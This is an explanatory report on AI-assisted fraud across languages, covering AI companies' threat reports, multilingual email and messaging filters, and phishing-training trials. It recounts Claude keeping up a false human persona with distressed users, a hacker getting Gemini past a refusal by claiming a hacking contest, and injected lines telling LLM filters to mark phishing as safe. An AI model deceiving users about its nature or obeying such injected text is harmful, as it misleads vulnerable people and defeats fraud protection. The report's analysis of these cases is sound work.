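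No single conversation revealed this fraud. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in the chat showed that the user was paying per message or had been promised a human. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, such as one where a user described a serious illness, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave evidence to Apple, Google and other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It does not say how it found the operation, or whether the studio's staff knew English.

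Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar help with languages, but for APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government. APT42 used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages and to understand foreign phrases while preparing to approach its targets. Google disabled the group's accounts but does not report how many victims there were.

### After the ban

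OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) says that large scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with a few changes. One had been filling WhatsApp groups with conversations between a fake investment expert and several fake investors. It had translated the whole exchange from Chinese in one go. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

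A ban costs a fraudster roughly the price of another account, plus the time it takes to get one. That cost may be rising. SecurityBrief reports that Google's threat analysts found average underground prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026. Bans could be raising prices by making working accounts scarce, but demand has also risen, and many buyers want the accounts for expensive models and computing power instead of fraud.

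Fraudsters can also divide their work between AI companies, which leaves each company with only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly use several models. The dating app studio used one company's model for conversation, another for the gig workers' suggested replies and a third for profile pictures. It also bought access through resellers who rotate accounts, which makes one customer look like many.

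Sharing evidence should hurt a fraudster more than a ban alone, because the fraudster also loses phone numbers, apps and websites that took time to set up. None of the companies has shown how much more damage it does. To find out, they would have to follow an operation for some months after a ban and count the new targets it reached.

### What the threat reports prove

These reports are good evidence that fraudsters use commercial models to work in foreign languages. The investigators saw the prompts, and in the British case one of them received the resulting text message. The companies choose which cases to publish and have an interest in looking vigilant, but some of what they disclose is embarrassing, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude kept up a false identity with people in distress.

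The reports are much weaker evidence of how common such fraud is, or how much of it the companies catch. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many accounts the company missed.

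Estimates of harm have a similar weakness, since they rely mostly on what scammers typed. In the operation OpenAI calls "Date Bait", Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men and used ChatGPT to translate their messages to each other. These messages suggest that they targeted hundreds of men at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not check these claims, and scam workers may exaggerate to please a supervisor. Its report also converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000 instead of about $1,200.

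OpenAI found that people used ChatGPT to check suspected scams millions of times a month, and estimated that the model was "being used to identify scams up to three times more often" than to commit them. If "millions" means at least two million, a ratio of no more than three implies at least about 670,000 fraudulent uses a month. OpenAI does not explain what counts as one use, or how it recognised the fraudulent ones. A scammer's request for a translation looks ordinary, so OpenAI probably undercounts fraud, and the true ratio may be lower.

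None of the threat reports described here estimates the share of fraud operations that a company misses, but companies could use outside tips to estimate it. Suppose WhatsApp identified 50 scam networks that use ChatGPT, without any help from OpenAI, and OpenAI had already banned 20 of them. OpenAI's detection rate among those networks would be 40%. Its rate for all networks would probably be lower, because a network careless enough for WhatsApp to notice is also easier for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI could publish this kind of detection rate without revealing its methods.

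The reports give no detection rates by language either. The gap between languages may be smaller for detection than for refusals, because payment details and internet addresses need no translation. The job scammers also gave OpenAI a Chinese version of every conversation they had in Kinyarwanda. A fraudster who needs a translator always leaves a second version like this, usually in a language with plenty of text for training a detector. An isiZulu speaker who asks for help in isiZulu leaves no second version. A company could measure the gap between languages by having testers run the same imitation scam from new accounts in ten languages, and recording how many accounts it bans in each language and after how many days.

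### Rules on fraud and persuasion

OpenAI's policies prohibit using its models' output for fraud or scams, and Anthropic's usage policy also forbids fraud. But Anthropic can often ban a customer on simpler grounds. The dating app studio, for example, broke the rule that only customers in supported countries may use Claude, which Anthropic can establish without proving that anybody lost money.

Persuasion is harder to write a rule about because advertisers and charities use it legitimately, so developers tend to restrict deception instead. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave, a business may give Claude a human name and personality, but Claude may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The dating app studio told its personas never to disclose that they were automated, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange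 that Anthropic sampled, although Anthropic does not say how often users asked.

The three companies have taken different positions on whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks that they test for before releasing a model:

- OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It chose to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework is meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
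- Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its concern was a model that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the result.
- Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on the ground that nobody yet understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

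Fraud falls below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the Consumer Federation of America's generous estimate of AI-enabled fraud in the United States was only $6.3 billion in 2025. Google's category is broader, but it would not clearly cover the Tampere email either, because a short note about an invoice does not require unusual persuasive power. However companies classify persuasion, stopping ordinary fraud depends on usage rules and the people who enforce them.

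### Verified access and its price

Strict monitoring causes trouble for security professionals because their accounts look like those of criminals. Hackers can also pose as legitimate users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker linked to China whom Gemini refused to help until the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition.

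Under verified access, the AI company checks who the customer is instead of relying on what the customer claims. OpenAI began offering this to security professionals in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic argues that advanced biology models need a similar arrangement because a filter cannot reliably detect what an expert intends to do with an answer. For phishing exercises, an AI company could ask for proof that the customer is a registered security firm and that the employer has agreed to the test. It could also limit the account to sending links to the security firm's own site.

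Verification makes an account more valuable to steal. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An AI company would therefore have to keep monitoring verified customers, though it could look for different signs, such as a sudden change in a customer's working hours or in which employers the customer tests.

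This monitoring requires the company to store conversations and sometimes to let staff read them. Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company stores nothing, which suits a hospital or a law firm but removes the history that monitoring depends on. Anthropic reports that some users have abused such contracts to avoid its controls. For everyone else, the loss of privacy depends largely on how often the system raises false alarms. If a service has 100 million honest users and its system wrongly flags one in a thousand, investigators could read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people.

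Some fraudsters give AI services information about their victims, who never chose to use those services or agreed to share that information. Scammers in the Indonesian operation gave ChatGPT lists of their victims, with an estimate of how much they could still take from each. The Americans on the dating apps thought they were writing to a possible partner, and some wrote about illness or despair. Anthropic's investigators came across those messages while working to stop the fraud.

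## How email and messaging services filter fraud in different languages

Most of the evidence an email service has, such as the sender's address, the link and the sender's earlier emails, is the same whether the email is in Finnish or English. The wording depends on the language, and in some of the most expensive frauds it is nearly the only evidence the service has.

### An email's path through the checks

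The service usually starts with sender authentication, which consists of three standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its email.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which shows which domain signed the email and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the address the recipient sees belongs to a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner ask for the rejection of emails that fail.

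If the supplier in the Tampere example has set up all three, the fraudster cannot simply put the supplier's real address on the email, so they need a lookalike domain or a hijacked account.

The service then checks the sender's reputation, including the age of the domain, how much email it sends and how many recipients have reported it. High volume exposes a mass campaign, but the Tampere fraudster sends only one email. The fraudster's new domain is a warning sign, although honest new companies also have new domains.

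Next, the service compares links and attachments with lists of known threats, and may open linked pages to analyse them. A classifier then scores the text. Finally, the service delivers the email, adds a warning, moves it to the junk folder or holds it in quarantine.

| Check | Depends on language? | Email from a lookalike domain | Email from the supplier's hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | No | Passes | Passes |
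| Sender reputation | No | Doubtful, because the domain is new | Passes, thanks to years of honest email |
| Links and attachments | Addresses and files no, the text of a webpage yes | Fails if the service recognises the fake login page | Fails if the service recognises the fake login page |
| Text | Yes | Depends on the classifier | Depends on the classifier, and the fraudster can copy the supplier's style |
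| Warning or quarantine | Only the wording of the warning | Likely if an earlier check raised doubts | Unlikely unless the link or text reveals the fraud |

According to *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025), many email defences focus on metadata and protocols, so they miss phishing that a trained person would recognise just by reading it.

The text matters most when a fraudster uses a hijacked account to send an invoice with a new account number and no link. The first two checks then work in the fraudster's favour, and the third has only an ordinary document to examine. The hijacked account's provider has the login records, but a different company often delivers the email.

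### One flagged email in 3,949

Czybik and colleagues report that in the field experiment in Braunschweig, the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. They take this as a sign that phishing is hard to recognise from its language.

However, the team had exempted its sending server from the spam filter. If the 3,949 emails came from that server, the result shows mainly that the exemption worked. The paper does not explain how the team tested them, and the number matches none of its totals for emails sent or delivered. It is fairly close to 4,010, the number of tailored emails the team's system generated, so the team may have run most of those through the filter separately.

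Even a separate test would be weak evidence about a real campaign. The links led to a harmless training page, so a check of the page would have found no fake login form. On the other hand, the system chose from only 12 invented senders, or about 276 spear phishing emails per sender. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that the sender names could have become a reliable signal once that pattern emerged. A filter could use this signal in any language, but a fraudster could avoid it by inventing more senders.

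### Links and webpages

*An effective detection approach for phishing websites using URL and HTML features* describes a detector that checks a page's web address, links and text. The address and link checks work in any language, but the text checks depend on English.

A filter can use a list of known phishing web addresses without understanding the language of the message, but somebody has to find each address quickly. *PhishVN*, a dataset of phishing links aimed at people in Vietnam, reports that most phishing addresses disappear within hours to a day. A campaign can last much longer because it moves between addresses.

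The lists also cover some regions better than others. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2025), in *Beyond the west*, submitted phishing pages to Google Safe Browsing, which popular browsers use to warn users. In tests from 2023, it recognised 176 of 4,092 English pages (4.3%), 26 of 6,935 pages in other Western languages (0.4%) and 1 of 565 Chinese pages (0.2%). It raised almost no false alarms.

These rates don't measure how well people were protected when the pages were new. Some of the pages were at least a year old, and Google may have removed dead addresses from its list. The English pages came from a newer collection than those in other Western languages, which could explain part of that gap. But age cannot explain the Chinese result, because most of the Chinese pages were only a few months old.

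The gap also exists in the other direction. The Chinese service VenusEye recognised 82% of 100 English phishing pages and 74% of 100 pages in other Western languages. VirusTotal, which combines dozens of lists popular in the West, recognised 97% of the same pages. Someone who lives in one region and visits websites from another may therefore have weaker protection than either region's residents.

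For smaller European languages, the main problem is false alarms. *Phishing detection on webpages in European non-English languages based on machine learning* (Komosný, 2025) found that existing detectors too often flagged legitimate local pages as phishing. A detector that accounted for language cut the false positive rate by up to a factor of 10 and reached 99% accuracy in 12 countries, including Estonia. This is good evidence that filters can work well in smaller languages, although the study covered webpages, not emails.

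### False alarms in four languages

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, compared the same emails in several languages. They took 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails in English, had them machine-translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, and asked three language models to classify them. The counts in the table follow from the percentages they published:

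| Language | Claude Sonnet 4: phishing caught | Legitimate emails flagged | GPT-4o: phishing caught | Legitimate emails flagged | Grok-3: phishing caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 9 | 41 |
| Bangla | 9 | 52 | 8 | 22 | 9 | 75 |
| Chinese | 9 | 29 | 8 | 24 | 9 | 76 |
| Hindi | 9 | 42 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 70 |

The models caught nearly all the phishing in every language, but they flagged more legitimate email as phishing outside English. Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other three languages. GPT-4o's rate changed much less, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

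For Claude, the gap in false positive rates between English and Bangla is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6% in English and from 24% to 38% in Bangla. The study had only nine phishing emails, too few to measure the share caught with much precision. Catching eight out of nine is compatible with any true rate from about 57% to 98%.

Translation may have caused some of the false alarms. Two of the study's three prompts told the model to look for grammatical errors, so a legitimate email in clumsy machine-translated Bangla could look like phishing. Emails written by native speakers might have been wrongly flagged less often. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may have a smaller gap. The study is a reason to test filters in each language, but its percentages don't predict how today's filters will perform.

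### Precision when phishing is rare

Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are phishing:

precision = phishing emails caught / (phishing emails caught + legitimate emails flagged)

For Claude Sonnet 4, this gives 8 / (8 + 4) = 67% in English and 9 / (9 + 52) = 15% in Bangla. But 5% of the emails in the test were phishing, which is a lot for an ordinary inbox. If the true share is one in a thousand, a service that handles 100,000 emails receives 100 phishing emails and 99,900 legitimate ones. At the error rates in the test, the result would be:

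| Language | Phishing caught, out of 100 | Legitimate emails flagged, out of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89 | about 2,350 | 3.6% |
| Chinese | 100 | about 17,040 | 0.6% |
| Hindi | 100 | about 24,680 | 0.4% |
| Bangla | 100 | about 30,560 | 0.3% |

Someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would see about one false alarm in English and 15 in Bangla. People would soon stop taking the Bangla warnings seriously. The English filter would be a nuisance too, since 27 of every 28 warnings would be wrong.

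A filter that catches 89% of phishing could flag no more than about one in 1,100 legitimate emails if at least half of the emails it flags are to be phishing. Showing whether a filter is that accurate would take many thousands of legitimate emails, so a test with 170 is too small.

The other checks can improve the text classifier's precision by reducing the number of legitimate emails that reach it. If authentication, reputation and link checks flag 2% of legitimate emails and 80% of phishing for closer inspection, the classifier receives 80 phishing emails and about 2,000 legitimate ones. If its error rates stay the same, its precision rises to about 60% in English and 12% in Bangla. However, the other 20 phishing emails skip the text check, and those from hijacked accounts with a good reputation are likely to be among them.

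A service can also reduce false alarms by flagging only the emails its classifier rates most likely to be fraudulent, but then it misses more fraud. If the classifier is worse at telling fraudulent from legitimate email in Bangla, Bangla speakers get more false alarms, weaker protection or both. A low false positive rate in a given language is therefore not enough to show that a filter works well in that language.

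### A 97% detection rate with 18 legitimate emails

Heiding and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter and reported 97.25% detection accuracy on 381 emails, with no false positives. This looks far better than the results in Bangla and also better than those in English.

The earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), shows that only 18 of the 381 test emails were legitimate. The model caught 353 of the other 363, which gives the 97.25% figure. Even if the model wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails on average, a test with 18 of them would produce no false alarms about once in 19 attempts. At the 2.4% rate that Hasan and colleagues measured for a later Claude model in English, it would produce none about two times in three, so the two studies are compatible.

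All ten emails the model missed were among the 53 everyday phishing emails from public databases, of which it caught 81%. It caught all nine emails written by human experts and all 301 written by language models. But the researchers generated those 301 with their own tool, and 250 of them came from one set of instructions for 50 invented people. Those 250 may have been much more alike than emails from 250 different fraudsters would be.

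Claude also saw the sender's address and often gave it as a reason for suspicion. This makes the test more realistic than one with text alone, but less informative about language, because a strange address is just as suspicious when the email is in Finnish. An email from a hijacked account would not have contained this clue.

### Training a filter on Japanese

Instead of a large language model, a service can filter email with a much smaller classifier trained on examples of phishing and legitimate messages. The classifier needs less computing power to check millions of messages, but its training examples have to cover every language it is meant to filter.

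Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui, in *PhishLLM*, trained six small models on different mixtures of English and Japanese emails. Models trained only on English classified 42% to 55% of Japanese emails correctly. Labelling every email as phishing would have scored higher, because about 61% of the emails in the dataset were phishing. When a tenth of the training data was Japanese, accuracy rose to between 76% and 89%. The best result was 95%, with equal amounts of each language.

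This suggests that a modest amount of local data brings most of the improvement. The best model was multilingual, although two models made for Japanese came within a fraction of a percentage point of it.

The data have a serious weakness. Language models wrote all the Japanese emails, using only 20 authentic phishing emails as examples. Models that the researchers had trained on those examples wrote the phishing emails, and the original versions of the same models wrote the legitimate ones. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to tell which version had written an email, without learning anything about fraud. Some of the phishing emails ended with a note that they were simulations, and others contained nonsensical Japanese. The finding that English-only training failed is more credible than the 95% figure, which could easily be lower for real phishing.

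### Tests of newer models

In *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?*, Zhou (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 phishing emails that another model had written and addressed to fictional academics. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.0%, GPT-5 28.5% and GPT-4o 0.2%. But GPT-4o classified 95% of emails correctly in a balanced English test by Hasan and colleagues. Detection rates appear to depend as much on the emails and the instructions as on the model.

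More polished phishing was easier to detect. GPT-5 caught 76% of emails based on set fraud templates and 84% of those that had also passed a quality check. Perhaps a clear template contains more of the features that models associate with fraud than a vague email about a possible collaboration does.

Zhou also asked for the verdict in Chinese while leaving the emails in English. Detection fell by a few percentage points, such as from 28.5% to 24.6% for GPT-5 and from 99.0% to 97.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The language of the user's question seems to matter much less than the choice of model. But the test included no legitimate emails, so it could not measure false positive rates.

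Tests from 2026 gave mixed results on whether services should use large general models or small specialised ones. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) tested nine language models on real scams of many kinds. Larger models generally did better, and the language models were better at detecting unfamiliar scams than a small classifier trained for the task.

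In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), a Gemini model wrongly flagged 351 of 1,426 legitimate messages (25%), while two small, specially trained models with about 11 billion parameters wrongly flagged 4 each (0.3%). If one message in a thousand were a scam, even the lower rate would mean about 280 false alarms for every 100 scams. The two studies may both be right, since a specialised model can do very well on the kinds of scam it was trained on but miss a new kind.

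Filters that use language models are also vulnerable to instructions written in the email. Hasan and colleagues added a line to 1,000 phishing emails telling the model to classify every email as safe. It worked on 12.3% of the emails with Grok-3, 4.2% with GPT-4o and 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. In Zhou's test, a similar trick raised the share of phishing that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed from 1% to 21%.

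When Hasan and colleagues had phishing emails rephrased in professional business English, Claude missed 24 of 189 and GPT-4o missed 8, although both had caught nearly all the originals. Grok-3 caught all the rephrased emails, but it also flagged more legitimate emails than any other model. Fraudsters who use a language model to improve their writing may therefore get past some filters as well as deceive some readers.

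### What encryption hides from a messaging service

An ordinary email service can read the messages it delivers. WhatsApp and some other messaging services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the text. A classifier on the company's servers therefore cannot check the text for fraud in any language.

The company still knows which accounts contact each other, how often and when. A two-day-old account that has messaged 500 strangers is suspicious regardless of what the messages contain. Recipients can also report a conversation and send some of its text to the company. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said in August 2025 that it had banned 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year. The figure shows that a service can act on a large scale without reading private messages, but not what share of scam accounts it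 finds or how quickly.

Software on the phone can check encrypted messages for fraud, because the phone has to decrypt them to display them. The text doesn't have to leave the phone, but the model has to be small enough to run there. To use a larger model, a company has to send the text to its servers, which gives up part of the privacy that encryption provides.

Chat messages are also harder to classify than emails. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested language models on mobile scams that people had posted on Reddit. The models often caught fake delivery notices and road toll demands, which have a standard form and a link. They did much worse on scams that try to start a conversation, and raised too many false alarms for practical use. A romance scam may open with a greeting that seems to have reached the wrong number and contains nothing fraudulent. A phone that analyses several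 days of the conversation has a better chance of detecting the scam, if its software works in that language.

Phone calls add the problem of turning speech into text. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 recordings of scam and legitimate calls. The models did better with transcripts than with audio. Automatic transcripts worked about as well as ones corrected by a native speaker, so speech recognition errors do not seem to be the main obstacle in Turkish, though they may be in languages with worse speech recognition.

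### Where scam detection on phones works

Google introduced Scam Detection in its Messages app in English in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the phone analyses conversations with people who are not in the user's contacts, and the feature is on by default. Google receives the sender's details and recent messages only if the user reports the conversation.

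Scam Detection in Google Messages now covers more than 20 countries, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Jetstream's *Google Messages Scam Detection Expands to Over 20 Countries* (2026) dates the expansion to February 2026 and lists Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish among the supported languages. Each of these languages has hundreds of millions of speakers or a large, wealthy market. The list does not include Finnish or isiZulu.

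Coverage of phone calls is narrower. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature works only on certain Pixel phones in 12 countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Spain and the United Kingdom. The phone must have a SIM card from one of these countries and be in one of them, so a German customer loses the protection while visiting Finland. Users also have to switch the feature on, perhaps because people object more to software that listens to their calls than to software that reads texts from strangers.

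Google's Pixel phones can also check other companies' chat apps for scams. Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* says the phone analyses the notifications that supported apps show when a message arrives. The chat service does not have to cooperate or weaken its encryption. Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026) reports that this feature reached more countries in September 2026, on the Pixel 6 and newer. In the United States, Google's keyboard can now also warn users as they type a reply to a likely scam.

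*Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) reports that in October Google announced it would extend the notification feature to many other Android phones around the world. Google also announced an Enhanced Protection mode for Google Messages, which adds analysis on Google's servers and warnings about links from unfamiliar numbers. Users have to opt in, so they can decide whether better detection is worth the loss of privacy. The rollout began on October 23, according to *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* (Li, 2026).

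| Google feature | What it analyses | Where it works | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Detection in Google Messages | Texts from people who are not contacts, on the phone | More than 20 countries, several languages | On |
| Scam Detection for calls | Calls that may be scams, on the phone | Some Pixel phones in 12 countries | Off |
| Scam Detection for chat notifications | New messages from supported apps | Pixel 6 and newer in a growing number of countries; many other Android phones to follow | – |
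| Enhanced Protection | Texts, partly on Google's servers, and links | Google Messages, from October 2026 | Off |

A list of countries where a feature is available doesn't show how accurate it is. Google warns that its call detection makes mistakes, but none of these announcements gives a false positive rate or a detection rate for any language, so a Portuguese speaker can't tell from them whether the feature works as well in Portuguese as in English.

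Some warnings from other companies avoid the language problem because they do not depend on the message's text. Microsoft's email service can flag the first message from a sender. Apple's iPhones can put texts from unknown senders in a separate list. In October 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp would warn people who start sharing their screen with an unknown contact during a video call, because fraudsters commonly use screen sharing to steal bank details. These warnings can work equally well in Finnish and English once their short text is translated. But they also appear when an unknown sender is honest, and they do not help when a fraudster has taken over a friend's account.

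### What a service gains and loses by filtering

Hiding a genuine message harms a service much more than delivering a fraudulent one. If it hides a genuine invoice, its own customer misses a payment and complains, whereas if it delivers a fraudulent invoice, the recipient or a bank loses the money. A service that considers only its own interests will therefore let through more fraud than is best for everyone.

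Competition corrects this to some extent. Employers can switch email security suppliers after a fraud, and Google uses scam protection to promote its phones. But these pressures are weaker for languages with few users. Collecting examples, testing a classifier and hiring people to review its mistakes cost about the same for Finnish as for German, but German has many times as many users to spread the cost over. The Japanese experiment suggests that a classifier may need only a modest amount of local data, so cost alone is a weak excuse for a large company.

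Advertising creates a more direct conflict of interest, because fraudsters pay the platform to run their adverts, while an email service earns nothing from a phishing email. In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and said it included many legitimate adverts.

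According to the same report, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold higher prices. Using that threshold amounts to counting one wrongful ban as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent advertisers alone. A ban can badly hurt an honest small business, so some caution is reasonable. But Meta also earns money from every fraudulent advertiser it leaves alone, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold reflects caution or self-interest.

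Filters would be easier to judge if services published their error rates for each language. A service could have native speakers check a random sample of flagged messages to estimate how many were flagged wrongly, and use customers' reports to estimate how much fraud it had missed. On an encrypted service, checking messages would require users' consent. A Finnish employer could then compare suppliers by both error rates for Finnish email, instead of relying on an accuracy figure for English.

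## What recipients and their employers can do

Once a fraudulent email gets past the filter, the recipient has to decide what to do with it. Employers can train recipients to judge emails better, use technology that makes a wrong judgement harmless, or install software that classifies emails for them. Nearly all large employers already rely on training, partly because regulators and insurers expect it.

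### How much training helps

Most programmes combine an annual course with embedded training, in which the employer sends simulated phishing emails and anyone who clicks a link sees a page that explains the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested an annual training course and training pages shown to employees who clicked on simulated phishing emails. They sent the emails to 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months. A random fifth of the employees saw only an error page when they clicked, while the rest saw one of four kinds of training page. The trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. How recently someone had taken the annual course made no measurable difference.

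The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. The untrained group's average click rate across the ten emails was 13.8%. If ten accounts staff each received one such email, training would lower the chance that at least one of them clicked from about 77% to 72%.

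The effect is small partly because few people read the training page. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. People who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who left theirs unfinished, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish a lesson and less likely to click.

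*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company received eight simulated phishing emails, and a random half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also entered passwords or took other dangerous steps 27% more often. In a small survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, so some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

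In a later trial with 4,554 employees, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found that training pages reduced future clicks. A short notice about the consequences of failing again worked at least as well, although it taught nothing, and they conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. Compulsory lessons for the most susceptible employees brought no significant improvement.

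*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a study of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Some watched lectures, some also did interactive exercises, and 462 had no training. Each then received one simulated phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% after lectures alone, 10.4% after lectures and exercises, and 9.8% without training. The reporting rates, in the same order, were 9.5%, 9.9% and 8.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

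However, 462 people are too few to rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 more, so it includes the benefit measured in San Diego. A study would need about 6,100 emails per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Training also seemed to work about 9 points better on the hardest emails than on the easiest ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall pattern not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern deserves another test with a larger untrained group, because language models make well-written, relevant emails easy to produce.

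### Why one study found a large improvement

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European holding company for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

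Everyone received training, so there is no way to know what would have happened without it. The emails also changed during the year, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. A shift towards emails that were easier to recognise as phishing could explain the whole improvement.

Tóth and colleagues also say that employees who failed once and took the lesson were 70% less likely to fail again. That figure is roughly the share, of the people who failed, who never failed again, which is 65% by the paper's counts. It does not compare them with untrained people. In the 15-month trial, 69% of the people who clicked did so only once, although half of the staff were in the untrained group.

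The opposite error is to compare people who clicked, and therefore received training, with people who did not. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied records of 19,341 university employees. Of those who had clicked on one simulated phishing email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of the others. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, so it does not show that training doubles the risk. After adjusting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated the combined effect of a click and the training page that followed it at between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

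| Trial | Employees | Untrained comparison group | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | A random fifth | Click rate 1.7 points lower |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 14,733 | A random half | 16% more clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | 4,554 | Yes | Fewer clicks, but a reminder did as well |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 462 people | No significant effect |
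| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 | None | Unsafe actions halved, cause unclear |

In the randomized trials, the effects of phishing training ranged from a small benefit to some harm. Employers can therefore expect little from the usual training, though a better kind may exist.

None of these trials measured whether anyone paid a false invoice. The test most relevant to the company in Tampere was a simulated email from a fake chief executive, which the company in the 15-month trial planned but cancelled because it confused staff.

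### Training in the recipient's language

None of these trials compared training in different languages. Tóth and colleagues wrote all their simulated emails in English, although many of the employees worked in Central and Western Europe. Purhonen found that local-language emails deceived such employees more often, so English-language exercises may underestimate the risk. Lain and colleagues include an "English version" of the emails from the 15-month trial, so the originals were apparently in another language. If so, the disappointing results are not limited to emails in English.

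*An Overview of Phishing Victimization* (2022) recommends considering language barriers when designing protection for non-native speakers. That is sensible, but employers still need a trial to find out what works. A Finnish company could give random groups a reminder in Finnish, one in English or none, then send everyone simulated phishing in both languages.

The content of the reminder may also need to change, because advice to look for bad grammar could now do harm by encouraging people to trust fluent messages. A more useful reminder would say that fraudsters can write perfect Finnish; many participants in Melanesia assumed the opposite about their own language. If the reminder matters more than the lesson, an employer only has to translate a few sentences.

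### Warnings at the moment of the click

Warnings worked much better than training in the 15-month trial. In groups of about equal size, employees who saw no warning on the simulated phishing emails clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 times for those who saw a detailed one. But the company added these warnings only to simulated phishing, so employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, many warnings would appear on legitimate emails, so people would take the warnings less seriously.

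An employer can also make people examine a link before it opens. *URL Inspection Tasks* tested small exercises such as retyping the domain name. In an online role-play with 2,673 participants, the share of phishing emails that succeeded fell from 74% to 35%. When the web address had a swapped letter, like the domain in the Tampere example, the share fell from 79% to 17%.

The exercises took 7 to 10 seconds on average, so the researchers recommend using them only occasionally. They also work only if people know the correct address. A clerk who has never looked closely at the supplier's domain could retype the false one without noticing.

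### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

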